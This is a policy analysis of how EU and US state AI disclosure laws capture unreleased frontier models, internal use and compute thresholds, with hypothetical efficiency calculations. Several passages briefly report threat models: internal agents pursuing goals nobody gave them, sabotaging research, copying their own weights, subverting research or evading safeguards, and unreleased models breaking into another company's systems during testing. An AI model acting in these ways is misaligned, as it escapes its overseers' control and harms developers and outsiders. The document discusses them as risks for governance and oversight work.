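# What Government Disclosure Rules Reveal About Unreleased AI Models and Secret Methods

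## Unreleased models, secret methods and the rules that ask about them

Companies that develop advanced AI have models they have not released and training methods they have not published. Outsiders who judge these companies by their products and papers therefore get an incomplete picture, often some months old. A company has a *hidden lead* when it has an advantage over its rivals in AI capability that outsiders cannot see from products or papers.

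Since 2025 several governments have required developers to disclose information about their most capable models. The European Union does this through its AI Act, and California through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois have passed laws that closely follow California's. The United States and Britain also run institutes that test some models before release, by agreement with the developers. Legislators and officials set up these laws and institutes mainly to reduce the risk of serious harm, not to rank companies. Whether a government can also use them to learn which company is ahead depends partly on whether the facts relevant to risk are also the facts that give a company its lead.

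### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developer produces a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. In pre-training, thousands of chips adjust them over weeks or months so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any passage but follows instructions badly.

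Later training makes the base model useful. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they may keep a "helpful-only" version that never refuses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, describes experiments on base and helpful-only models as ordinary industry practice. The public gets neither, so even a released model can have a less restricted version inside the company.

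The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities as well as ordinary quality. Testing overlaps with *internal use*, in which a developer uses its own model for coding, research or training other models. Release comes last, and access can be open or limited. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields must apply for Mythos.

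Most outsiders first meet a model at release, and by then the developer's staff may have had it for a long time. Stix and colleagues collected the few publicly known delays. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before customers got it. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared. These cases are few and old, so they are a weak guide to how long companies hold models back today, but they show that the delay can last many months. Staff also use unreleased models for real work. Anthropic reported that during prerelease testing its newest models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

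### What a lead can consist of

An unreleased model is the most obvious source of a hidden lead, and the most tangible, since someone with access can run it, test it and record the date its training ended. A company may also have an unpublished technique, such as a way to generate training tasks, grade answers or get the same ability out of fewer chips, which it can apply to one model after another. Staff know-how is even harder to identify. Researchers learn which experiments are worth running, which promising ideas fail at large scale and when to distrust a good result. They leave much of this unwritten, and can take it with them when they change jobs.

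All of these were present in a case from July 2025, when OpenAI announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary-school students. The model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or tools. It solved five of the six problems, and three former medallists graded its proofs at 35 points out of 42. Publicly available models did far worse. The evaluation site MathArena had just tested several of them on the same problems, and The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze. Different people graded the two sets of answers, so the 22-point gap is approximate, but no plausible difference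 in grading would close it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that GPT-5 would arrive soon but that OpenAI did not plan to release a model with gold-medal ability "for many months". GPT-5 came out in early August without that ability. For a while, anyone who read the news knew that OpenAI had a better model than any it had released.

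OpenAI's model was well ahead of what the public could use, but on this test it was level with at least one competitor's. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) notes that a Google DeepMind system reached the same score at the same olympiad. A government that had received a full account of the model from OpenAI, and nothing from Google, could easily have concluded that OpenAI led the industry.

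The public learned less about the techniques than about the model. Noam Brown, one of the three researchers on the team, attributed the result to "new experimental general-purpose techniques" and gave no technical details. His colleague Jerry Tworek added that the same reinforcement learning system was behind two other OpenAI announcements that week. One was ChatGPT agent, which ran on an earlier version of the system and an older base model. The Decoder's account implies that customers were already using some of the method's output while the strongest version stayed inside OpenAI, though they could not have known this from the product.

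The project took three people a few months. Sheryl Hsu, another of the three, told Scientific American that they had worked out fairly general methods for grading answers with no single correct form and for keeping a model making steady progress on a hard problem for hours. Others at OpenAI were already applying these methods outside mathematics. No outsider could have determined when that began or measured its extent.

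The pattern recurred on a larger scale on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published new mathematical results from what it called an "internal frontier model". *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of papers at 722. OpenAI disclosed more than it had the year before, including, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results and an estimate that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also said it was working to release the model.

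A month later, a company reported using another company's unreleased model. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced on 6 November that it had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its research system ran "a non-public Anthropic model" and had a complete proof on the third day of the run. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it.

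In this case, a company other than the developer was using an unreleased model. The case also shows why it is hard to judge a model's ability from a striking result. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not know how much of the work to credit to the model and how much to PSI's harness, the software that organises what the model does. He had heard about the proof several weeks before the announcement and kept it secret until then. PSI gave no name or version for the model. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three days after the announcement, but an outsider cannot tell from PSI's account whether its system had used an early copy of them or something stronger.

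The public learned about all these models because a company chose to announce a result. A company that wants to keep its lead secret can publish nothing.

### Why a government might want to know

Security is one reason. Stealing an internal model gives a thief the most advanced technology, while rivals have already had time to study a released one. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, builds on this difference. It argues that a foreign state might find it cheaper to steal a model than to train one, because the cost of a single training run is approaching $1 billion and American export controls restrict the necessary chips. It cites two security lapses. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, but not a model itself. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally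 leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models.

The second half of the argument is that developers have a growing incentive to keep their best models internal. A model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors cannot buy it, and this incentive strengthens as models get better at research. Such models also become more attractive to thieves, and a saboteur who corrupted one could affect the later models it helps to train. AI Frontiers' commentary concluded that policymakers were "flying blind" and called for compulsory transparency about internal systems and earlier government testing. California enacted SB 53 the following month, so the complaint is partly out of date, though how much depends on what the new reports contain.

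Public safety is another reason, because an unreleased model can cause harm even if nobody steals it. Regulators can usually wait until a product reaches customers, because those are the people it might hurt. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay by the evaluation organisation METR, argues that this reasoning fails for powerful AI. Employees could misuse a model in secret. An AI agent working inside the company could pursue goals nobody gave it, sabotage research or copy its own weights elsewhere. Merely storing the weights carries a risk, because a company that stops using a model can remain a target for theft. In July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during testing, an actual case of harm to outsiders before release.

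Stix and colleagues also describe how a company could gain power by using AI to do the work of its own researchers. It might go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, improve its models faster, and use the better models to improve the next ones. Income from selling access could come to look small compared with these gains, giving the company reason to sell less and publish less. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders have so far been able to follow the pace of AI progress and extrapolate from it. If progress sped up in secret, governments would lose this way of forecasting it when they most needed it, and a private company might gain enough economic and political power to disrupt democratic institutions before anyone noticed.

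Much of this is conjecture, as the report acknowledges. It found no public evidence on what companies allow their internal systems to access, and only limited evidence on how long they hold models back. The leading companies also still sell their best work. OpenAI has said it intends to release its mathematics model, and Anthropic has launched Fable 5.2, which suggests that the commercial incentive to release models is, at least so far, stronger than the argument assumes. But the conjecture can justify some reporting even if it is unlikely to be true, because in the situation it describes the usual evidence would disappear, and a government that waited for that evidence would find out late.

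Reporting also carries a security risk. METR grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection against theft. Every report to a government creates another copy of the secret. This is a good argument for keeping reports confidential but a weak one against requiring them at all. The existing rules keep much of the sensitive material from the public.

### The instruments

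Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, and lawmakers who act without it may entrench bad rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a response to that problem. In its account, the law lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies some ways to check it.

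Congress has not enacted a comprehensive AI framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), so the states have moved first. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports. Illinois followed that summer with a law that starts on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its duties on safety frameworks and audits start a year later. Developers there will send summaries of the risks of internal use to the state's emergency agency, and incident reports to the attorney general as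 well, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Until January 2027, California's law is the only one of the three in force. The state laws and the EU's strictest duties apply only to developers or models above certain thresholds.

| Instrument | In force | Who reports | Who receives | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; enforceable by the Commission since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with further duties for the most capable | AI Office of the European Commission | Mostly not; providers publish a summary of their training content |
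| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with further duties for large ones | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | In part: safety frameworks and transparency reports, but not internal-use summaries or incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | New office in the Department of Financial Services | In part: transparency reports; incident reports go to the state |
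| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers | State emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents | In part: frameworks and transparency reports; internal-use summaries go to the state |
| Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Voluntary, so no date in law | Developers that agree to tests | The two institutes | Only what an institute or developer decides to publish |

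## What a government would need to learn to see a lead

To *see a lead*, a government has to learn that one company has an advantage, how large the advantage is against particular rivals, what produces it and how long it may last.

A government can know one of these things without knowing the others. OpenAI's olympiad announcement, for example, revealed that the company had a better model than any it sold, but not how it compared with Google or how soon others might catch up. How long a lead lasts depends heavily on what produces it. If a company is ahead only because its training run finished first, a rival may catch up when its own run ends. A lead from a better training method can last longer, because the company can use the method in its next model too.

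### Reports about risk, capability and method

A developer can report how likely its model is to cause serious harm, what the model can do, or how the company built it. A report on risk can be true and complete without showing which developer is ahead. Suppose two companies each conclude that their internal models pose little risk. One may have a weak model, and the other a much stronger model with good safeguards. Because risk depends on both the model and its safeguards, nobody can infer the model's abilities from the conclusion alone.

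Something close to this happened with the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR was allowed to read. The public version said that AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, whether or not they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It also found it plausible that they already had.

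METR also spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team saw data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis. Because this estimate mainly compares Anthropic with its own past, the company could have doubled its pace and still be behind other companies.

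METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives outsiders its conclusion but discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. When a House of Commons committee asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused for the same reason in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked to see the full version in confidence by 11 December.

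As Anthropic's reason for the redactions suggests, the information that would best explain a lead is often the information that would help a rival close it. Companies therefore have much more reason to withhold it than a conclusion about risk, so a government should expect to get conclusions more easily than explanations.

### Five conditions

A disclosure rule can reveal a hidden lead only if five conditions hold:

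1. The rule covers the developer.
2. The rule covers the model before release.
3. The report contains the model's capability or the method behind it.
4. The report is true and complete.
5. The recipient can compare the developer with its rivals.

If any of these fails, the lead stays at least partly hidden from a government that relies on the rule, though the government may still hear of it from an announcement or an employee. A government learns nothing through a rule that doesn't cover the developer, but if only the comparison fails, it may know a lot about each company and still be unable to rank them. The report can cover either capability or method, because test results alone can show that a lead exists and how large it is. Without the method, though, a government will struggle to tell where the lead comes from or how long it may last.

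*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a proposed federal act, and finds three gaps in how they handle internal use. One, which it calls scope ambiguity, is that it is often unclear whether internal use triggers a duty. The California and New York laws, for example, mention models that a company uses "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. The federal bill would prohibit some deployments, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

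The gap that Kwon and Casper call static compliance comes from the way internal models change. A product has versions and release dates, but a company can retrain an internal model every day, connect it to new tools or split it into several variants. They imagine a system that a company assesses in January and modifies daily through February. By March the system may be substantially more capable, yet if the company classes each change as immaterial, it doesn't have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary.

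A gap remains because regulators know less than developers about internal models. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors all produce evidence about a released model, but they can't examine one that stays inside the company. A regulator may therefore not know enough to use its powers to request information.

Kwon and Casper trace all three gaps to product-safety law, where duties begin once a company has developed a product and sells it. They concede that wider duties could burden ordinary research and expose trade secrets, but point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have found ways to handle confidential material. They studied the legal texts as of January 2026, when California's law had just taken effect, so they could not judge how companies would report in practice. Scope ambiguity affects whether a rule covers a model before release, while the other two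 gaps affect whether a report is complete and whether anyone can tell if it is. The paper does not address comparison between companies, and a law could close all three gaps without making such comparison possible.

### Putting a number on better methods

What would a report have to contain? It helps to separate how much computing a company uses from how well the company uses it. Let C be the number of operations, or FLOP, in a training run. Let A be the company's *efficiency factor*, meaning how many times less compute its methods need than published methods to reach the same capability. The *effective compute* E of the run is then

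E = A × C.

A company that uses only published methods has A = 1. A company with A = 5 gets as much from one operation as published methods get from five.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Alder uses published methods and Birch uses secret ones with A = 5. Alder's effective compute is 2 × 10^26 FLOP and Birch's is 10^27, so Alder would need a training run five times as large to match Birch's model.

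If both companies reported their training compute, the reports would be identical, and a legal threshold based only on compute would cover both or neither. Neither would file an incident report if nothing had gone wrong. Both might truthfully describe the risk from internal use as low. Their capability reports would differ, but only if they ran the same tests with similar effort and the tests were hard enough. If Alder's model already scored almost perfectly on a test, Birch's could score little higher. Reports on method would differ if they were more specific than "improvements in training data and reinforcement learning", which either company could write.

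Birch could also use its advantage to save money. It could train a model as good as Alder's with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The two companies' capability reports would then match, and they would differ only in compute, which would make Birch look smaller and weaker. A government therefore needs to know both capability and compute for both companies before it can begin to estimate A.

The same example shows why it is hard to say how long a lead will last. If published methods halved the compute needed every year and Birch didn't improve its own methods, its fivefold advantage would last about 2.3 years, the time it takes to halve the compute needed about 2.3 times. If Birch kept improving at the same rate as everyone else, the advantage would never shrink. If one of its researchers took the main idea to Alder, the advantage could disappear as soon as Alder had trained a new model. Alder could also match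 Birch's model without learning any new methods if it could afford five times the compute.

The formula simplifies by treating A as one fixed number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking improvements in compute efficiency and describes several difficulties that also apply to A. One is that some methods help more as training runs grow. The paper cites a comparison between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Those runs are billions of times smaller than Alder's, so a value of A from small experiments could be badly wrong for a frontier model.

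Efficiency also differs from the best performance a company can reach. Chan and colleagues give the example of a benchmark on which reaching 50% takes less compute every year while the best score stays at 75%. Conversely, if a secret method produced an ability that published methods could not reach with any amount of compute, A would have no finite value. A can also differ between tasks, since a company might be five times as efficient as others in mathematics but no more efficient in writing. Better data can raise A as much as better algorithms can, so a high A could come from either. And since C counts only training, the formula misses any advantage from running a model for longer, as when OpenAI's olympiad model worked on problems for hours. A is best used as a rough summary of how much better a company's methods are.

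### What researchers would have developers disclose

Neither California's law nor the EU's Code of Practice, a set of detailed commitments that companies can sign to comply with the AI Act, specifies which facts about internal models a developer should report. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes 15 questions to fill this gap. The questions cover models that do what the paper calls privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the developer's core systems. They apply whether or not customers can use the same model.

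| Category | What the developer would disclose | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to released models, such as a shared family | What safety training the model probably had, and which models shape later ones |
| Capabilities | Scores on a few public benchmarks of AI research and software work | Whether ability has jumped |
| Capabilities | Share of internal inference (computing for running models) that goes to these models | How capable they may be, and how fast research is being automated |
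| Capabilities | Broad differences in ability from released models | Whether there are step changes, for example in hacking |
| Usage | Kinds of task | Whether the model does high-risk work, such as producing training data |
| Usage | How long it runs without human steering | How large an accident could be |
| Usage | Share of changes to the training pipeline that human experts review, and how | Where errors or sabotage could pass into later models |
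| Safety mitigations | Safeguards in place | Whether precautions are adequate |
| Safety mitigations | Stress tests of those safeguards | Whether they still work under attack |
| Safety mitigations | Scores on tests of misalignment and of how easy the model is to monitor | Whether the safeguards suit the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses | Whether the developer has considered threats such as a model changing its own weights |
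| Governance | Staff policies and reporting channels | Whether employees can raise concerns |
| Governance | Behaviours it watches for and planned responses | Whether it manages risk adequately |
| Governance | How it reviews its practices | Whether they keep up with changing models |
| Governance | Who has access | How great the insider risk is, and how few people control the model |

Charnock and colleagues weigh the risks of disclosure by category. Answers about capabilities could reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model's release. Evidence that a company was moving compute into internal research might also make rivals feel pressure to do the same. Running the benchmarks regularly also takes considerable work. Answers about usage could reveal a company's workflows, including uses that no competitor has thought of, and a company that lets its models work with little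 supervision might attract criticism. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model get around them. Governance answers could embarrass a company with weak procedures. The researchers worry that this would discourage companies from examining themselves closely, and that some would excuse poor practices by pointing to a competitor's worse ones.

They would address most of these objections by publishing summaries and giving the details confidentially to regulators and auditors. A developer could also briefly delay revealing publicly which family a model belongs to. They propose a new report after every significant change in internal use and at least every 90 days. They admit that confidentiality does not remove every objection, because a company may fear how the regulator itself will judge what it reads.

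A government could learn a good deal about safety from these answers, but less about whether a company has a lead. Only the capability questions bear directly on a lead, and none of the 15 is about total training compute or the method. Alder and Birch could give identical answers on safeguards and governance. Benchmark scores might distinguish them, but Charnock and colleagues note that the two benchmarks they suggest may be close to saturation for the strongest models. They also pick out four questions to ask first because these offer large benefits with little burden on companies. Three concern monitoring, safeguards and human review. The fourth is how the company's internal models differ in ability from its public ones. A large difference could mean either that the company is ahead of its rivals or that it is slow to release.

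The definition also excludes any unreleased model that does no privileged work, however capable it is. Charnock and colleagues treat unreleased models as a related but separate problem, and note that the abilities of the most advanced ones may be especially hard to assess.

They acknowledge that a developer could understate its models' risks when nobody can check, but think the incentive is weak because a written record could later be used against the company. This argument is more convincing for safety than for detecting a lead. An accident may expose a false statement about safeguards, but a company that understates its model's ability may never face an event that exposes the understatement.

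### Measuring the automation of AI research

If AI does more of a company's research, the company may improve its models faster than its past record would suggest, which could affect how long a lead lasts. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of this automation. Some come from experiments, such as testing AI on research tasks, comparing it with human teams, and checking whether a company would catch a model that tried to sabotage its work. Others come from staff surveys or from records of how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-written work contains, and how often models try to subvert the research. The rest describe the organisation: the number of researchers, how compute is divided between activities, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and what AI systems may do without approval.

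The easiest measures to collect are not always informative. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as highly feasible and hardly sensitive, partly because subjective answers are of little use to a competitor. That subjectivity also limits their use to a government. Charnock and colleagues mention Anthropic's disclosure that its staff reported a fourfold average gain in productivity from its Mythos Preview model. METR later put the gain in the speed of progress, which is a different measure, at about twofold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

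How a company divides its compute is more useful for seeing a lead. Chan and colleagues would have companies report how many FLOP go to pre-training, later training, experiments, internal use and customers. These figures would clearly show if a company moved a large part of its compute from customers to its own research agents, even if it released nothing. The researchers rate this information as highly sensitive because it exposes a company's resources and research productivity, and they recommend that companies report it to governments confidentially. They recommend the same for the share of spending that goes to compute, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and attempts by models to subvert research.

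That list of recommendations omits improvements in compute efficiency, the measure closest to A. As Chan and colleagues define it, the measure would also not fully show who is ahead, because it tracks change from one year to the next. If Alder and Birch each halved the compute they needed, both would report a twofold improvement, but Birch would still be five times as efficient as Alder. To learn A, a government would need a common baseline, such as the compute that published methods need to reach the same score on the same test.

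All these measures are limited as forecasts. Most record automation that has already happened. A company might automate nearly all of its research and gain little speed because people still have to choose the direction. If it then automated that last step, progress could accelerate sharply while the measures barely changed. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) adds that forecasters rely on trends in what is easy to measure, which may not show how close AI is to doing AI research.

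Companies may also define their categories differently, which would make their figures hard to compare. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might collect some of the data as industry-wide totals, which would protect each company's secrets. A government could use such totals to track how fast AI research as a whole is being automated, but it could not tell from them that Birch was ahead of Alder.

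## Which developers the rules cover: compute and revenue thresholds

Lawmakers did not want to burden every company that trains an AI model, so each law applies only above certain thresholds. The EU bases its threshold on how much computing went into a model. The American states consider both computing and the company's revenue. Both measure size, so they can miss a fairly small company that is ahead of its rivals because it has better methods.

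### The EU's threshold

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which it defines as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can test a model before it exists, the Act also presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. A much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Developers whose models pass only the lower threshold have duties on documentation and copyright, but not on assessing systemic risk.

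The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count. The general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For many language models a provider can approximate a training run as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the line. Fine-tuning and other later training go on top. So does the computing that produces private synthetic data, including data the company throws away: if a model writes 100 samples and the company keeps ten, all 100 count. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%, so the true figure behind a reported 1.2 × 10^25 could be as low as 8.4 × 10^24.

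The exclusions matter more for a hidden lead. The European Commission does not count compute that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it, and gives the example of exploratory research that produces more efficient training techniques. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP on experiments, discover a much better method and train a frontier model with it using 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The official count for that model would be 8 × 10^24, which omits the research that produced the lead. There is a practical case for the exclusion, since one experiment may inform many later models and nobody could divide its compute among them fairly.

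A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Companies reserve chips well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before a large pre-training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the two weeks start then, which can be before any training has taken place. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking its total, because later training may push the model over.

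The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider estimated it. Officials get this figure early, and every notifying company reports it in the same unit. But the notification covers only compute, C, so officials cannot work out the efficiency factor, A, from it. Whether a company must notify at all about a model it means to keep in-house depends on how the Act treats models that never reach the market.

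A provider can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission strongly advises such a provider to describe the architecture, data processing and training techniques, and to include actual or forecast benchmark scores. A provider that accepts the classification does not have to include any of this in its notification, so at this stage the Commission gets its fullest accounts of method from providers that contest the presumption.

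The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Without a designation, the Commission does not expect providers below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or follow the safety and security rules, so someone has to notice the model before those rules apply. The criteria for designation include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). An unreleased model has no outside users, and panel members cannot try it out. The panel is also new, and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

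The 2026 amendments left the compute threshold unchanged, despite pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that in February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, became applicable on 27 July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists new deadlines and a new prohibition among its changes, but nothing on the compute threshold. The Act lets the Commission change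 the threshold by delegated act, without a new law.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's compute threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a *frontier developer* as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to train with that much compute. It becomes a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

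| Provision of SB 53 | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a frontier model on deploying it | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to Cal OES | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing covered staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments on deployment | No | Yes |
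| Send Cal OES summaries of risk assessments of internal use | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Only large developers must file the one regular report about internal models, and only they face the civil penalty. A smaller frontier developer that conceals a critical safety incident breaks the law, but the Attorney General cannot seek that penalty against it.

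Earlier versions of the bill covered more developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) records that legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and dropped models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the Legislature. California would have to pass another statute to change its thresholds, while the EU can change its own by delegated act but so far hasn't.

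New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also target large frontier developers, so a company too small for California's upper tier will probably fall outside both laws.

From January 2027, New York requires large frontier developers to register with the new office in the Department of Financial Services. SB 53 requires neither registration nor anything equivalent to the EU's notification, so Cal OES has to infer who is covered from the documents it receives. A register makes it easier to spot a company that has stopped submitting documents. It will not help with a company that is below the thresholds, or one that wrongly concludes from its own calculations that it is.

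### How a better method lowers the count

Effective compute is E = A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency relative to published methods and C is training compute, so a company needs only C = E/A to reach a capability that requires effective compute E. If a capability requires 2 × 10^26 FLOP with published methods, a company whose methods are A times as efficient needs (2 × 10^26)/A FLOP.

| Efficiency factor A | Training compute needed | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
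|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | Above | Above |
| 5 | 4 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
| 25 | 8 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

The finished model is equally capable in every row, but it no longer meets California's definition once A reaches 2, and the EU's presumption no longer applies once A reaches 20. A better secret method therefore makes it less likely that anyone has to report the model.

How much this matters depends on the company. One with plenty of chips would probably use a better method to train a stronger model with the same compute, and it would stay above both thresholds. A company that is already a large frontier developer in California does not lose that status by training one smaller model. But the internal-use summaries concern its *frontier models*, and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP is not one, however capable it is. Even a fully covered company could therefore have a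 strong internal model that it need not include in its California summaries.

Both laws could completely miss a newcomer with few chips and a very good idea. That may be an unlikely way to take the lead in AI, but it is the one governments would be least prepared for.

Some methods improve a model's results without adding to its training compute. A developer can give a finished model more time or a better harness, or run many copies of it and pick the best answer. Two companies could therefore get very different results from models trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, and both models would have the same compute count under either law. Under the EU's method, if a company trains its next model on private data generated in those long runs, the compute used to generate the data counts towards the next model. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data generation.

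### How fast the lines drift

Published methods improve as well, so the same number of operations can train a more capable model each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP after three years would match one trained with 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, a 23-fold gain. The three-year gain would be sixfold if the halving took 14 months and nearly 150-fold if it took five.

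These figures are based on models released up to 2023. They may not reflect the reinforcement learning and long running times behind much of the progress since, but they are good enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate. Bertuzzi dates the EU's threshold to 2023. On the central estimate, a developer can now stay under it with a model whose capabilities would have needed more than twenty times as much compute in 2023.

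By the same estimate, doubling efficiency takes eight months of ordinary progress, and a twentyfold gain takes nearly three years. So in the example above, a company eight months ahead of published methods could bring its model under California's threshold. To get under the EU's, it would need a lead of almost three years, which would take an exceptional breakthrough. The size of that lead is the best argument for the EU's lower threshold.

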